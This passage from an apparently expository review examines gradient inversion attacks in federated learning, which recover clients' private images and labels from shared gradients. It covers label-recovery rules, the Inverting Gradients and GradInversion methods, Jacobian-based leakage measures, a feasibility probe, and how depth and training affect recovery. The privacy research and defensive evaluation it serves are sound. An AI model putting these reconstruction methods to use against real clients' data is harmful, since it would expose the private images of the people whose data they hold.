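Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the derivative is negative for the correct class and positive for all the others.

The client sends gradients of weights, not of scores, but they still reveal the correct class. The gradient of the weights leading to class i is the derivative above multiplied by a, the layer's input, which is the same for every class. If a has no negative entries, as after ReLU or the sigmoid, only the correct class has negative weight gradients. For example, suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to three classes, the second class is correct and a is (1, 2). The weight gradients are then (0.2, 0.4), (−0.5, −1) and (0.3, 0.6). The rule works on an ordinary ResNet without any changes, because the layer's input is an average of ReLU outputs, which is never negative. If a can have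 negative entries, the attacker looks for the class whose gradient points in the opposite direction from all the others.

The rule holds for any weights, trained or random. Zhao and colleagues tested it on LeNet with random weights, running each experiment 1,000 times. The rule found the correct label every time, while optimizing the image and label together found it in 89.9 percent of runs on handwritten digits and 79.1 percent on a set of faces with 5,749 classes. Knowing the label also makes the search for the image easier. In one example, 90 iterations produced a face about as good as the older attack's after 200. With the wrong label, the negative gradients would belong to the wrong class, and no image could match the observed gradient exactly. The label can itself be private information, because in a face-recognition set it identifies the person in the picture.

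As Zhao and colleagues presented it, the rule needs a separate gradient for each image. In a batch, positive values from other images can outweigh one image's negative value. *See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the lowest entry in each class's weight gradient instead of the sum of the entries. For a batch of K images, it picks the K classes with the lowest values. On validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this recovered 99.5 percent of the labels in batches of 8 and 98.1 percent in batches of 96, compared with 96.1 and 82.1 percent using the sum. The method assumes that no class appears twice in a batch.

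### Matching the gradient's direction

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, attacked residual networks without removing ReLU or the strides. They took the label as known and minimized

1 − ⟨∇L(x, y), g⟩ / (‖∇L(x, y)‖ · ‖g‖) + α · TV(x)

over images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. TV is total variation, which adds up the differences between adjacent pixels. It is large for noise and small for most photographs, so the term steers the search towards smooth images.

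The argument for cosine distance is that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the network has already learned an example, while its direction carries more information about the example itself. For example, the observed gradient might be (0.03, 0.04), which is small because the network is well trained. One candidate image produces (0.3, 0.4), which has the right direction but is ten times too long. Another produces (0.04, −0.03), which has the right length but is perpendicular. Their Euclidean distances from the observed gradient are 0.45 and 0.07, so a Euclidean search would favor the second candidate. Their cosine distances are 0 and 1, so a cosine search would favor the first. However, cosine distance cannot distinguish two images whose gradients differ only in length.

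Geiping and colleagues also replaced L-BFGS with Adam, an optimizer that uses running averages of past derivatives instead of a curvature estimate. They gave Adam only the sign of each pixel's derivative, so a pixel with a tiny derivative counts as much as one with a large derivative. This idea came from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. They ran up to 24,000 iterations, each requiring roughly twice as much computation as a training step.

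They compared the new attack with the older combination on 100 CIFAR-10 images, allowing L-BFGS 16 restarts because it often fails from a bad starting point. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels.

| Network | Weights | Euclidean distance with L-BFGS | Cosine distance, total variation and signed Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet with sigmoid | random | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| LeNet with sigmoid | trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
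| ResNet20-4 | random | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet20-4 | trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The older attack was nearly perfect on a smooth, shallow, untrained network and much worse everywhere else. The new attack never came close to the older one's best PSNR of 46 decibels, but it produced recognizable images on the ResNet. Both attacks received the same gradients, so the older attack failed on the untrained ResNet because its search missed a good deal of recoverable information in them. Geiping and colleagues thought the new attack's images from the trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one, despite their lower PSNR.

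Unlike the table, which changes several things at once, their ablation on a trained ResNet-18 and ten images changes one at a time. The full attack reached 20.1 decibels. Switching to Euclidean distance lowered this to 15.1, and switching to L-BFGS lowered it to 5.1. Removing total variation made almost no difference (20.0). The optimizer therefore mattered more than the distance measure, for which the attack is best known.

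The attack also recovered some full-size ImageNet photographs from trained networks as deep as ResNet-152. Two pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, came out clearly, but almost nothing usable was recovered from a picture of a black swan. Objects were often out of position in the reconstructions, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. Geiping and colleagues concluded that deep networks are as vulnerable as shallow ones, but later experiments have cast doubt on this. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* describes only a few of the ResNet-152 images as recognizable.

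### GradInversion: batches of ImageNet photographs

Yin and colleagues, at NVIDIA, tried to recover whole batches of 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photographs from ResNet-50. Their attack, GradInversion, first works out the labels and then minimizes five terms:

0.001 · Σₗ ‖∇L(x, y)ₗ − gₗ‖ + 0.0001 · TV(x) + 0.000001 · ‖x‖ + 0.1 · N(x) + 0.01 · ‖x − x̄‖.

The first term adds up the Euclidean distances between the gradients at each layer l. The next two penalize rough images and large pixel values. N(x) penalizes activations whose means and variances differ from known batch normalization statistics. The terms have different scales, so their coefficients do not show which ones matter most.

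The last term deals with the shifts in object position that Geiping and colleagues had noticed. Searches that start from different noise tend to find similar objects in slightly different places. GradInversion runs several searches at once, eight in the main tests, and pulls each image x towards a consensus x̄. After 5,000 iterations, it starts aligning the images with one another before averaging them, and repeats this every 100 iterations. Each update also includes random noise to encourage exploration. One batch takes 20,000 iterations.

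The table shows the scores for batches of 8. Yin and colleagues aligned each reconstruction with its original before computing PSNR.

| Reconstruction | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| Gradient distance only | 10.75 | 0.919 |
| Adding the two pixel penalties and N(x) | 12.06 | 0.655 |
| Adding a consensus by plain averaging | 12.26 | 0.578 |
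| Full method, with aligned consensus | 12.93 | 0.484 |
| Full method, without the batch's own statistics | 11.24 | 0.633 |
| Attack of Geiping and colleagues | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| Attack of Zhu, Liu and Han | 10.25 | 1.319 |

Matching the gradient alone produced noisy images in which features of one photograph appeared in another. Most of the improvement came from knowledge about images and from combining searches. The best scores also require the means and variances of the client's own batch. When the attacker had only the network's stored averages, GradInversion's PSNR fell below that of the Geiping attack, although its LPIPS was still better. Yin and colleagues argue that distributed training commonly shares batch statistics. Du and colleagues rank attackers' assumptions from 0 (readily available) to 5 (unrealistic). They put total variation at 1 and batch statistics at 4, because clients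 do not usually have to send the statistics.

Every PSNR in the table is low enough that a flat gray rectangle might match it. Yin and colleagues therefore also tested whether a reconstruction identifies its original. They searched the original dataset for the photograph most similar to each reconstruction and counted how often it was the right one. At a batch size of 48, the search found the right photograph for about 28 percent of images. The share nearly doubled for batches made up of the image with the largest gradient in each class. This is much stronger evidence of leakage than the PSNR, but the search compared a network's pooled features, so a match does not imply an accurate copy. Some reconstructions lost whole objects, including a diver and a bird. Text stayed blurred, and faces came out with eyes, noses and mouths in the wrong places.

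The choice of network also helped the attack. The main tests used a ResNet-50 that had learned its features without labels, through MoCo v2, before the researchers trained its last layer to classify. LPIPS worsened from 0.484 to 0.584 on a ResNet-50 with standard training, and to 0.693 on a standard ResNet-18. Du and colleagues cite the MoCo v2 network as an example of evaluating an attack under conditions that favor the attack.

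### Conflicting results on distance

Yin and colleagues also tested cosine distance and found that Euclidean distance worked better, based on the final gradients rather than the images. The Euclidean search ended at a Euclidean distance of 3.84 from the observed gradient, and the cosine search at 5.97. The Euclidean search also reached a lower cosine distance (0.110 compared with 0.139), so the cosine search evidently missed images that were better by the measure it was minimizing. This may be because cosine distance has a different scale, which affects its balance with the competing penalties in GradInversion.

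This result is consistent with the example of the two candidates because GradInversion uses Euclidean distance differently. A squared distance over the whole gradient gives the most weight to the layers with the largest mismatch. GradInversion adds up unsquared distances layer by layer, which limits that effect and so keeps some of the benefit of ignoring length. The survey reports that SAPAG, another attack from 2020, uses a weighted distance for a similar reason, since large gradient values dominated the early stages of recovery. In *GI-SMN* (2024), an attack that uses no prior knowledge of the data, cosine distance and mean squared error performed about equally well. The evidence favors tuning the choice of distance for each network and optimizer, so a failed attack with one distance is only limited evidence that a network is safe.

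### Changes since 2021

The objective of attacks that search over pixels has hardly changed since 2019. Du and colleagues use one definition for these attacks, a gradient distance plus a weighted penalty. Carletti and colleagues, who reviewed 107 publications from 2016 to 2025, describe the same two parts. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses this objective, with label recovery as the first step.

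Newer attacks mostly change the information given to the search or the space being searched. Guo and colleagues describe one that statistically separates a batch's features, then uses them to guide reconstruction. Another searches over a smaller encoded version of the image, so it has fewer values to find. Other attacks search among the outputs of a pretrained image generator.

The early methods are still standard tests. Guo and colleagues chose the Geiping attack to represent pixel searches in their experiments, again with 24,000 iterations. They judged this kind of attack the most practical because it needs no generator, extra data or altered model, but called its performance unsatisfactory. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tests defenses against five attacks, including iDLG and the Geiping attack.

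Searches also remain unreliable. Carletti and colleagues note that they have no mathematical guarantee of convergence and are highly sensitive to the architecture, initialization, training state, batch size and training algorithm. The same review names a ResNet trained by FedSGD with small batches as the most vulnerable scenario for these attacks, so residual networks are not necessarily safe. A small, smooth network can still leak far more, as in the 46-decibel result on an untrained LeNet. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, found that existing attacks still handle variations in initialization poorly early in training. They traced the problem mainly to changes in the sparsity of the shared gradients (how many of their entries are zero) and proposed an attack that recovers a coarse image first and then refines it.

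## When a gradient determines an image, and when a search can find it

A search that ends in noise may have failed because the gradient is ambiguous. Many images produce that gradient or one very close to it, and the attacker cannot tell which image the client used. It may also be that only the right image fits the gradient, but the search never reaches it. A better optimizer can fix the second problem but not the first.

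Even with a single pixel, different images can produce the same gradient, and a search can miss the right image when only one fits. Suppose the gradient has one entry, which depends on the pixel's value x as x(x − 0.6)². This rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.032 at x = 0.2, falls back to 0 at x = 0.6 and then rises again. If the client's pixel is 0.7, the attacker observes 0.007, which values of about 0.02 and 0.48 would also produce. If the client's pixel is 0.9, the attacker observes 0.081, which no other value produces. But a search that starts below 0.6 and moves in small steps stops at 0.2, because every nearby value gives a worse match.

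A successful attack shows that the gradient held enough information, even if other attacks fail on it. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks on gradients that a convolutional network computed from photographs of faces. The original attack of Zhu, Liu and Han reached a PSNR of 13.2 decibels, and the Geiping attack reached 17.1. The paper's own attack, which uses the gradient to steer a pretrained image generator, reached 41.1. The generator had learned from other faces, which probably helped, but general knowledge of faces could hardly reproduce one person's pixels with a typical error below 1 percent of the brightness range. Most of that detail must have been in the gradient, and the older attacks failed to recover it.

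Failed attacks are harder to interpret. *From Risk to Resilience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls judging a system by attacking it "inherently unreliable", because a later attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that earlier work cannot separate the strength of a defense from the computational limits of the attack. For two-layer networks, it derives an error that an algorithm can achieve and a lower bound on any attacker's error, and the two scale the same way with the problem's dimensions.

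Information theory has a version of the same distinction. *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (Mo, Borovykh and colleagues, 2021) points out that Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. The paper instead measures "usable information", which is what a specified family of attacks can extract, so the same gradient can give different attackers different amounts of information.

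### Counting weights and pixel values

The simplest test for ambiguity compares the number of weights with the number of pixel values. Du and colleagues state it as a theorem about a network with p weights and a batch x of B images, each with D values. If p < B·D, then some non-zero change Δ to the batch leaves its gradient Φ(x) unchanged, so Φ(x + Δ) = Φ(x).

Their proof treats the change in the gradient as a linear function of Δ. A linear system with fewer equations than unknowns always has a non-zero solution, so some small change to the images leaves the gradient the same to first order. This doesn't guarantee that the gradient stays exactly the same. For example, x₁² + x₂² is one number computed from two pixels, but only one pair of pixels gives 0. For typical images and a smooth network, though, other images do produce exactly the same gradient, and they form a continuous family around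 the original.

Comparing the number of pixel values with the number of weights does not explain why attacks fail on a single photograph. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, or 78 for every value. A batch must therefore contain at least 78 photographs before its values outnumber the weights and ambiguity is certain. Yet Du and colleagues found that attacks on ResNet-18 worked well only at resolutions below 64 by 64 and with batches of fewer than 30 images. Thirty images of 32 by 32 pixels have 92,160 values, less than 1 percent of the number of weights. Du and colleagues attribute the gap partly to ambiguity caused by the model's sparsity and partly to the attacker's limited computing power, which constrains the search. Zhu and Blaschko found with their three-filter network that a gradient can be ambiguous even when weights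 outnumber pixel values.

### The input-gradient Jacobian

A better test asks how strongly the gradient responds to each possible change in the image. For small changes, the input-gradient Jacobian J, with one row per weight and one column per pixel value, gives the answer:

Φ(x + Δ) ≈ Φ(x) + JΔ.

The singular value decomposition of J splits any change to the image into perpendicular patterns of pixels, each with a singular value σ. To first order, adding a pattern of length 1 to the image changes the gradient by a vector of length σ, so the gradient doesn't change if σ is zero, and the change is hard to detect if σ is tiny.

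Consider a gradient with two entries, computed from two pixels:

g₁ = x₁ + x₂ and g₂ = 0.01 · (x₁ − x₂).

The first entry, g₁, depends on total brightness, and the second, g₂, depends very faintly on contrast. The corresponding singular values are 1.41 and 0.0141. The image (0.6, 0.4) gives the gradient (1, 0.002), and solving the two equations recovers it exactly. If g₁ contains an error of 0.005, the attacker computes (0.6025, 0.4025), which looks the same as the original, but the same error in g₂ gives (0.85, 0.15). The second error changes the recovered image 100 times as much because solving for a pattern means dividing by its singular value.

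A small singular value also slows the search, even without noise. Suppose the attacker minimizes the squared distance by plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.25. The first step fully corrects the total brightness, but each step removes only a ten-thousandth of the remaining error in contrast, so 90 percent of that error remains after 1,000 steps and 9 percent after 24,000. The attacker cannot speed this up much, since any step size above 0.5 makes the brightness diverge.

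Someone who saw only the image after 1,000 steps might conclude that the gradient held no information about contrast. Small singular values therefore make it hard in practice to tell whether the gradient is ambiguous or the search has failed. The signed updates used by Geiping and colleagues would solve the problem in this example, which may partly explain why the choice of optimizer mattered so much in their ablation.

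### Estimating the error in the recovered image

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, turned this kind of reasoning into a measure of risk. Their inversion influence function estimates how far the recovered image moves when a small error δ enters the gradient. With J arranged as above, it is

I(δ) = ‖(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀδ‖,

the length of the least-squares solution to JΔ = δ. In the two-pixel example, I is 0.0035 for the error in g₁ and 0.35 for the error in g₂. If every gradient entry contains independent Gaussian noise of variance s², the expected squared error is s² times the sum of 1/σ² over all patterns, so the smallest singular values dominate. A high value of I means that the noise protects the image well.

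The inverse takes a lot of computation for a deep network, so Zhang and colleagues also use a lower bound, ‖Jᵀδ‖/σ²ₘₐₓ, which requires only products of J with vectors. In the example, the bound is exact for the error in g₁ but 10,000 times too small for the error in g₂. The bound can therefore greatly understate how much a small singular value protects the image.

In tests on LeNet, Zhang and colleagues added noise of the same size in four different directions for each image. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error was close to the predicted multiple of 1/σ². On CIFAR-10, the prediction was only a lower bound on the error. Noise in some directions gave almost no protection, so the size of the noise is by itself a poor measure of how safe an image is. With ResNet-152 and noisy gradients from ImageNet photographs, lower bounds close to zero coincided with better LPIPS scores. An owl and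 a beagle remained recognizable in the reconstructions, but a German shepherd and a panda did not.

The influence function does not model the search. It assumes a perfect attacker and a single best-fitting image for every gradient, so it predicts zero error for any network when there is no noise, and it cannot explain why attacks fail on clean gradients. In deep networks, JᵀJ is often close to singular, which makes the inverse unstable. In those cases, Zhang and colleagues add a small constant to the matrix and tune it to fit the measured errors, so the agreement with those errors is weaker evidence for the method.

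Xu and colleagues allow for an attacker who recovers only part of the image. They define the invertibility loss, InvLoss, as the smallest squared error that any map from the gradient back to the image can achieve. Read literally, this is always zero, because a map could ignore the gradient and simply return the right image. The definition becomes useful once they restrict the attacker to a linear inverse that recovers the k patterns with the largest singular values. The loss is then at most

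Σᵢ₍ᵢ₎₍>ₖ₎ (vᵢ · x)² + C,

where vᵢ is the i-th pattern, the sum runs over the patterns after the k-th, and C stands for what the linear approximation misses. A low value means a high risk. For the image (0.6, 0.4), an attacker with k = 1 recovers (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.02. With k = 2 the error is zero.

The bound depends on the order of the singular values but not on their size, so someone has to choose k. Noise can limit k by hiding the faint patterns, and so can stopping the search too early, as in the 1,000-step search. InvLoss therefore covers both causes of failure but does not distinguish between them.

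### Two readings of a large Jacobian

Other measures reduce the Jacobian to its overall size, or norm, and researchers disagree about whether a large norm is a good or a bad sign. Du and colleagues consider it a sign of resistance. Their Input-Gradient Smoothness Analysis (IGSA) scores an image x by

IGSA(x) = K / Σₖ ‖J(xₖ) · ω‖,

where the xₖ are K random images very close to x (10,000 of them in the experiments) and ω gives more weight to layers near the image. A high score means that the gradient changes little when the image changes. Du and colleagues argue that such a function is smooth and easy to optimize, so a high score indicates vulnerability.

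Meng and colleagues consider a large norm a sign of vulnerability, because a gradient that changes sharply with the image should reveal more about it. They define Reconstruction Vulnerability (RV) as the largest Frobenius norm of J (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) over a dataset. They estimate it by averaging over 310 images and 1,000 random directions. Mo and colleagues also use the gradient's sensitivity to the input as an indicator of leakage.

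| Measure | Score that indicates vulnerability | Property of J that indicates vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion influence function | low | no small singular values |
| InvLoss | low | the recoverable patterns contain most of the image |
| IGSA | high | small norm |
| Reconstruction Vulnerability | high | large norm |
| Gradient sensitivity | high | large norm |

Meng and colleagues tested RV by attacking six networks with their generator-based method, using clean gradients and images of 256 by 256 pixels. The fully connected networks have three to five layers. The table shows the PSNR in decibels on three image sets.

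| Network | RV | CelebA (faces) | LSUN (scenes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.17 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 8.71 | 45.1 | 26.4 | 25.4 |
| VGG-16 | 10.74 | 40.8 | 22.8 | 29.7 |
| Small convolutional network | 18.51 | 41.1 | 26.0 | 27.4 |
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 20.85 | 45.1 | 34.4 | 25.1 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 52.73 | 43.4 | 38.3 | 28.0 |

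They conclude that networks with higher RV consistently give better reconstructions. The table supports this for ResNet-18, which has by far the lowest RV and the worst reconstructions, and roughly supports it for the LSUN scenes. Among the other five networks, RV does not predict the order of reconstruction quality on faces or ImageNet. ResNet-18 is also the only residual network in the group, so its result cannot show that the small norm protects it.

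Their theory does not settle the matter either. It includes an upper bound on the reconstruction error that is proportional to the norm of J, so a larger norm allows a larger error. RV, however, treats a larger norm as a greater risk. This mismatch may arise because the bound measures error as a difference between gradients rather than between images.

The two reasons for failure may reconcile IGSA with RV. When the norm is large, every pixel might strongly affect the gradient, which reduces ambiguity, but the objective might also be steep and uneven, which makes the search harder. IGSA would then measure the difficulty of the search, and RV the amount of information.

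This works only in part. If a small norm made the search easy, ResNet-18 should have been easy to search, yet the attack failed on it. A small norm also does not establish that the gradient was ambiguous. If the client multiplies the loss by ten, the gradient and J both grow tenfold, so RV rises tenfold and IGSA, before any normalization, falls to a tenth. But the same images match the gradient as before, and a search by cosine distance is unchanged. The scale of J matters when noise of a fixed size is present, which is the case the influence function describes.

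The norm also depends mostly on the largest singular values, but the smallest ones make the image hard to recover. Removing g₂ from the two-pixel example would make the contrast impossible to recover, yet the norm would fall by only 0.005 percent. A small J doesn't guarantee an easy search either. In the one-pixel example, J is zero at x = 0.2, where the search gets stuck.

The experiments behind IGSA and RV make different comparisons, so they do not contradict each other. Du and colleagues normalize IGSA separately for each network and track it during training. High scores went with better reconstructions. Meng and colleagues use RV to compare different networks. A direct test would compute both measures on the same networks, with all gradients scaled to the same length.

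### Probing the path from noise to the image

All these measures describe the Jacobian at or near real images, but a search usually starts from noise. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues designed a test of the whole route for the 2026 revision of their study, now titled *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They call it the target-interpolation feasibility probe. It requires the client's real image, so it is a tool for evaluating a system rather than for attacking one. It works as follows:

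1. Take a noise image x₀ and the real image x*, and draw the straight line x(α) = (1 − α)x₀ + αx* between them.
2. From a point on the line, take a short step towards x* and record how much the gradient distance falls.
3. From the same point, try ten steps of the same length in random directions.
4. Check whether the best random step lowers the distance more than the step towards x* does.
5. Repeat this along the line and for ten different noise images. The non-specificity rate ν is the share of cases in which a random step wins, averaged over α from 0 to 0.9.

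The random steps are needed because a falling distance would prove little by itself. Moving along the line removes noise as well as adding the real image, and the distance might fall for any picture with less noise. For the same reason, Valadi and colleagues leave total variation out of the objective. They also make the random steps smooth, by generating noise at a quarter of the image's resolution and enlarging it, because pixel-level noise would be too weak a comparison.

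A rate near 0 means that the step towards the real image almost always beats the random steps. If it were no better than another random step, it would lose 10 times out of 11, a rate of about 0.91. The probe takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes, while a single attack takes around 10,000 iterations, each of which requires more computation than one such pass.

Attacks failed in every configuration for which the probe found no preference for the real image. Valadi and colleagues explain that the search then has no signal to follow, and they count this as a form of insufficient information. But the probe can give the same result when the gradient fits only one image. In the one-pixel example with a client pixel of 0.9, the distance increases all the way from 0.2 to 0.6, although no other pixel matches the gradient. A high rate is therefore good evidence that a search from noise will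 fail, but it does not show whether the gradient is ambiguous. For one object detector, random steps often did better than the step towards the real image over most of the line, but the step towards the real image did better over roughly the last 30 percent. That detector's gradient may well contain information that a search from noise cannot reach.

A low rate does not guarantee recovery. Two image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, had rates of 0.09 and 0.01 on images of 32 by 32 pixels, yet attacks on them failed. An image of that size has 3,072 values, so ten random directions are a very small sample and may miss a direction that lowers the distance faster. An optimizer that follows such a direction leaves the line and may end at a different image with a similar gradient.

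Valadi and colleagues favor ambiguity as the explanation for these two networks. They started attacks from the real image mixed with varying amounts of noise, and found that the result was only about as good as the starting point. One would expect this if many images match the gradient about equally well. But the two-pixel search also keeps most of its initial contrast error for thousands of steps, even though only one image fits. Valadi and colleagues' signed updates would solve that small example, but they may not work as well on a network with thousands of faint patterns.

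The probe is also uninformative for full-size photographs. At 224 by 224 pixels, the rate was 0 for every network, including those that resisted attack. Noise at a quarter of the resolution has 192 independent values for a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, but 9,408 for one of 224 by 224. With so many dimensions, a random step is very unlikely to do as well as the step towards the real image. Valadi and colleagues suggest using random steps with a fixed number of dimensions, or the step the optimizer would take. To test for ambiguity, they propose adding decoy images as alternative endpoints for the line.

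## How recovery changes with depth, width and training

Geiping and colleagues concluded in 2020 that deep networks are as vulnerable to gradient inversion as shallow ones. Guo and colleagues ran the same attack in 2025, found that it did worse on more complex networks, and recommended complex architectures as a defense. The effect of depth is hard to judge from such results because networks of different depths usually differ in other ways too, and training changes how much information any of them leaks.

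### Residual networks of different depth

Geiping and colleagues attacked ResNets of three depths on the first ten CIFAR-10 images. They also varied the width of ResNet-18, which they measured by the number of channels in its first blocks.

| Network | Average PSNR (decibels) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 16 channels | 19.02 | 2.84 |
| ResNet-18, 64 channels (the usual width) | 22.04 | 5.89 |
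| ResNet-18, 128 channels | 22.94 | 6.83 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.59 | 4.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.98 | 5.57 |

ResNet-18 has eight blocks, and ResNet-34 has sixteen of the same kind. At the usual width they differ only in depth, and the PSNR was 0.45 decibels lower for ResNet-34. ResNet-50 also has sixteen blocks, but each has three convolutions instead of two and outputs four times as many channels, so something other than depth could explain its slightly lower score. With ten images and standard deviations of around 5 decibels, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of depth.

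They also reconstructed one ImageNet photograph from both a trained ResNet-18 and a trained ResNet-152, the deepest network they attacked, and judged that both results exposed the image. Recovery is therefore possible with 152 layers, but results on other photographs were mixed, so depth may still matter. In the August 2025 version of their study, Valadi and colleagues add that the Geiping attack assumed inference mode, in which batch normalization uses stored averages and inversion is much easier.

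Guo and colleagues tested recovery of 64 CIFAR-100 images on networks from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101. Recovery got worse with depth, and single images on ResNet-50 were recovered less well than batches of 64 on ResNet-18. On an untrained ResNet-18, the recovered images had an average SSIM of 0.745 for single images and 0.513 for batches of 64. If the comparison between architectures also used untrained networks, single images on ResNet-50 must have scored below about 0.51. That would be a far bigger drop from ResNet-18 than the one-decibel drop in the Geiping experiment.

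The large drop is between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which differ in block type as well as depth. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 use the same type of block, so comparing them is a cleaner test of depth. Guo and colleagues used the same step size and total variation weight for all their CIFAR-100 attacks. Settings that suit ResNet-18 may suit ResNet-50 less well, which would make the deeper network look safer than it is.

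Comparisons between families of networks give no consistent ranking by depth. In *Beyond Gradients*, Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis (2022) attacked ResNets with 9, 18 and 34 layers and VGG networks with 11, 13 and 16. VGG networks are stacks of convolutions without skip connections, followed by large fully connected layers. They generally gave much worse reconstructions than the ResNets, although the deepest has fewer layers than ResNet-18. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) compared a five-layer LeNet, a seven-layer VGG and ResNet-18, and found the reconstructions visually similar. These three networks also differ in kernel size and skip connections, and the paper calls for a more extensive study of architectures.

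Usynin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on VGG. VGG lacks residual connections, which may carry the signal better, and it has so many weights that matching their gradients takes more computation. Their VGG-11 has 128.8 million weights, compared with 2.9 million in a small convolutional network that was easy to invert. But the number of weights is a doubtful explanation, because widening ResNet-18 from 16 to 128 channels in the Geiping experiment improved recovery by almost 4 decibels, even though it multiplied the number of weights by about 64.

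The same study gives some indirect evidence on depth within a network family. Its attack extends the Geiping attack by comparing the reconstruction's activations with those of images the attacker already has from the same class. The comparison helped most on the shallowest network of each family, on all five image sets. For brain scans, the average gain in PSNR was 5.5 decibels on ResNet-9, 2.5 on ResNet-18 and 0.6 on ResNet-34. On the VGG networks, the gain was 1.6 decibels with 11 layers and 0.3 with 13 or 16. Because these are gains over the Geiping attack, they show that the extra information was less useful on deeper networks, but they don't measure how much each network leaked.

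### Nine networks over 100 rounds

Du and colleagues tested nine networks throughout training: VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3. Five clients trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, making ten passes over their local data per round in batches of 128. In every round, the researchers ran the Geiping attack on the current model and recorded the PSNR, the model's accuracy and their smoothness score, IGSA.

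Recovery worked best early in training and failed later, as accuracy rose and the smoothness score fell. On VGG-11, the PSNR started high but stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds, which is worse than a flat gray rectangle can score. VGG-11 is the shallowest of the nine networks, so an attack can fail completely on a fairly shallow network. Even 15 rounds can be a lot of training, since a client that took part in all of them would have gone through its data 150 times.

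Du and colleagues draw conclusions about training stage, and their study was not designed to isolate the effect of depth. Their smoothness scores cannot be compared between networks. Comparing the networks' PSNRs in the same round would also mix the effects of depth and training, because two networks may fit the data at different speeds. A fair test would compare the networks at the same accuracy, or before any training.

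Training can also affect some networks more than others. It reduced the quality of the Geiping attack's reconstructions by 5.9 decibels on a ResNet, for example, but by almost nothing on LeNet. The ResNet therefore appears to leak more than LeNet when both are untrained, but less when both are trained.

### Why training makes recovery harder

As a classifier improves, its gradients shrink. If training raises the predicted probability of the correct class from 0.5 to 0.999, the error signal at that class's output goes from −0.5 to −0.001. Backpropagation computes every earlier layer's error signal from those at the output, so the whole gradient tends to shrink too.

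A smaller gradient alone would not hinder a search by cosine distance, but noise or rounding errors of a fixed size would hide more of it. Geiping and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a network that fits several images perfectly has a gradient of zero for all of them, so no attacker could tell them apart. They add that this rarely happens in practice, because training stops after a finite number of passes and usually alters the images at random.

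Guo and colleagues emphasize the gradient's direction instead. They argue that a trained network produces more similar gradients for different images, so more candidate images have gradients close to the observed one, which would be a form of ambiguity. Their main evidence is a two-dimensional map of gradients from CIFAR-100 images, in which the points for the trained network lie closer together. Such maps distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

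The reconstructions offer some support for this. Geiping and colleagues noticed that images recovered from trained networks shifted towards typical features of their class. A capercaillie, a large grouse, had bluer feathers than in the photograph, and an owl had large eyes. The gradient apparently still revealed what kind of object was in the picture, but not all of its details.

Usynin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-9 trained to 87.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Geiping attack averaged 11.2 decibels and their own attack averaged 12.5, and neither average indicates a recognizable image. They report far fewer successful reconstructions than on untrained networks, although some images remained clearly distinguishable with their method. The extra images help here because the penalty based on them does not shrink with the gradient.

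Training does not weaken every attack. Guo and colleagues tested a method that trains a separate network to turn gradients into images, and training the target model did not noticeably reduce its success. A malicious-server attack that isolates one image's gradient within a batch worked better on trained models, possibly because trained models extract more distinctive features. These results are consistent with the decline that Du and colleagues found, but they suggest that trained networks' gradients contain information that the usual search fails to use.

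Real clients may also leak less than some of these tests suggest, because Geiping and colleagues used validation images, which the networks had not trained on. In later rounds, a client mostly computes gradients on images that the model has already seen and usually fits better.

### Small design choices

Du and colleagues also changed one feature at a time in a small convolutional network. The original network has biases, ReLU, two max-pooling layers, one dropout layer, 3-by-3 kernels and a one-pixel border of zeros (padding) around each convolution's input. They scored the recovered images by LPIPS, where lower is better for the attacker, and treated images scoring above 0.1 as unrecognizable.

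| Change | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 |
| Remove max-pooling | 0.0000 |
| Remove ReLU | 0.0011 |
| Enlarge kernels to 4 by 4 | 0.0012 |
| Remove dropout | 0.0043 |
| Widen padding to 2 pixels | 0.0071 |
| Shrink kernels to 2 by 2 | 0.0299 |
| Remove biases | 0.0327 |
| Widen padding to 3 pixels | 0.0506 |
| Shrink kernels to 1 by 1 | 0.1507 |

Du and colleagues conclude that these choices significantly affect resistance. The scores in the table support this, but only the 1-by-1 kernels pushed the result past the paper's threshold for failure. The original network was easy to invert despite its ReLU and max-pooling.

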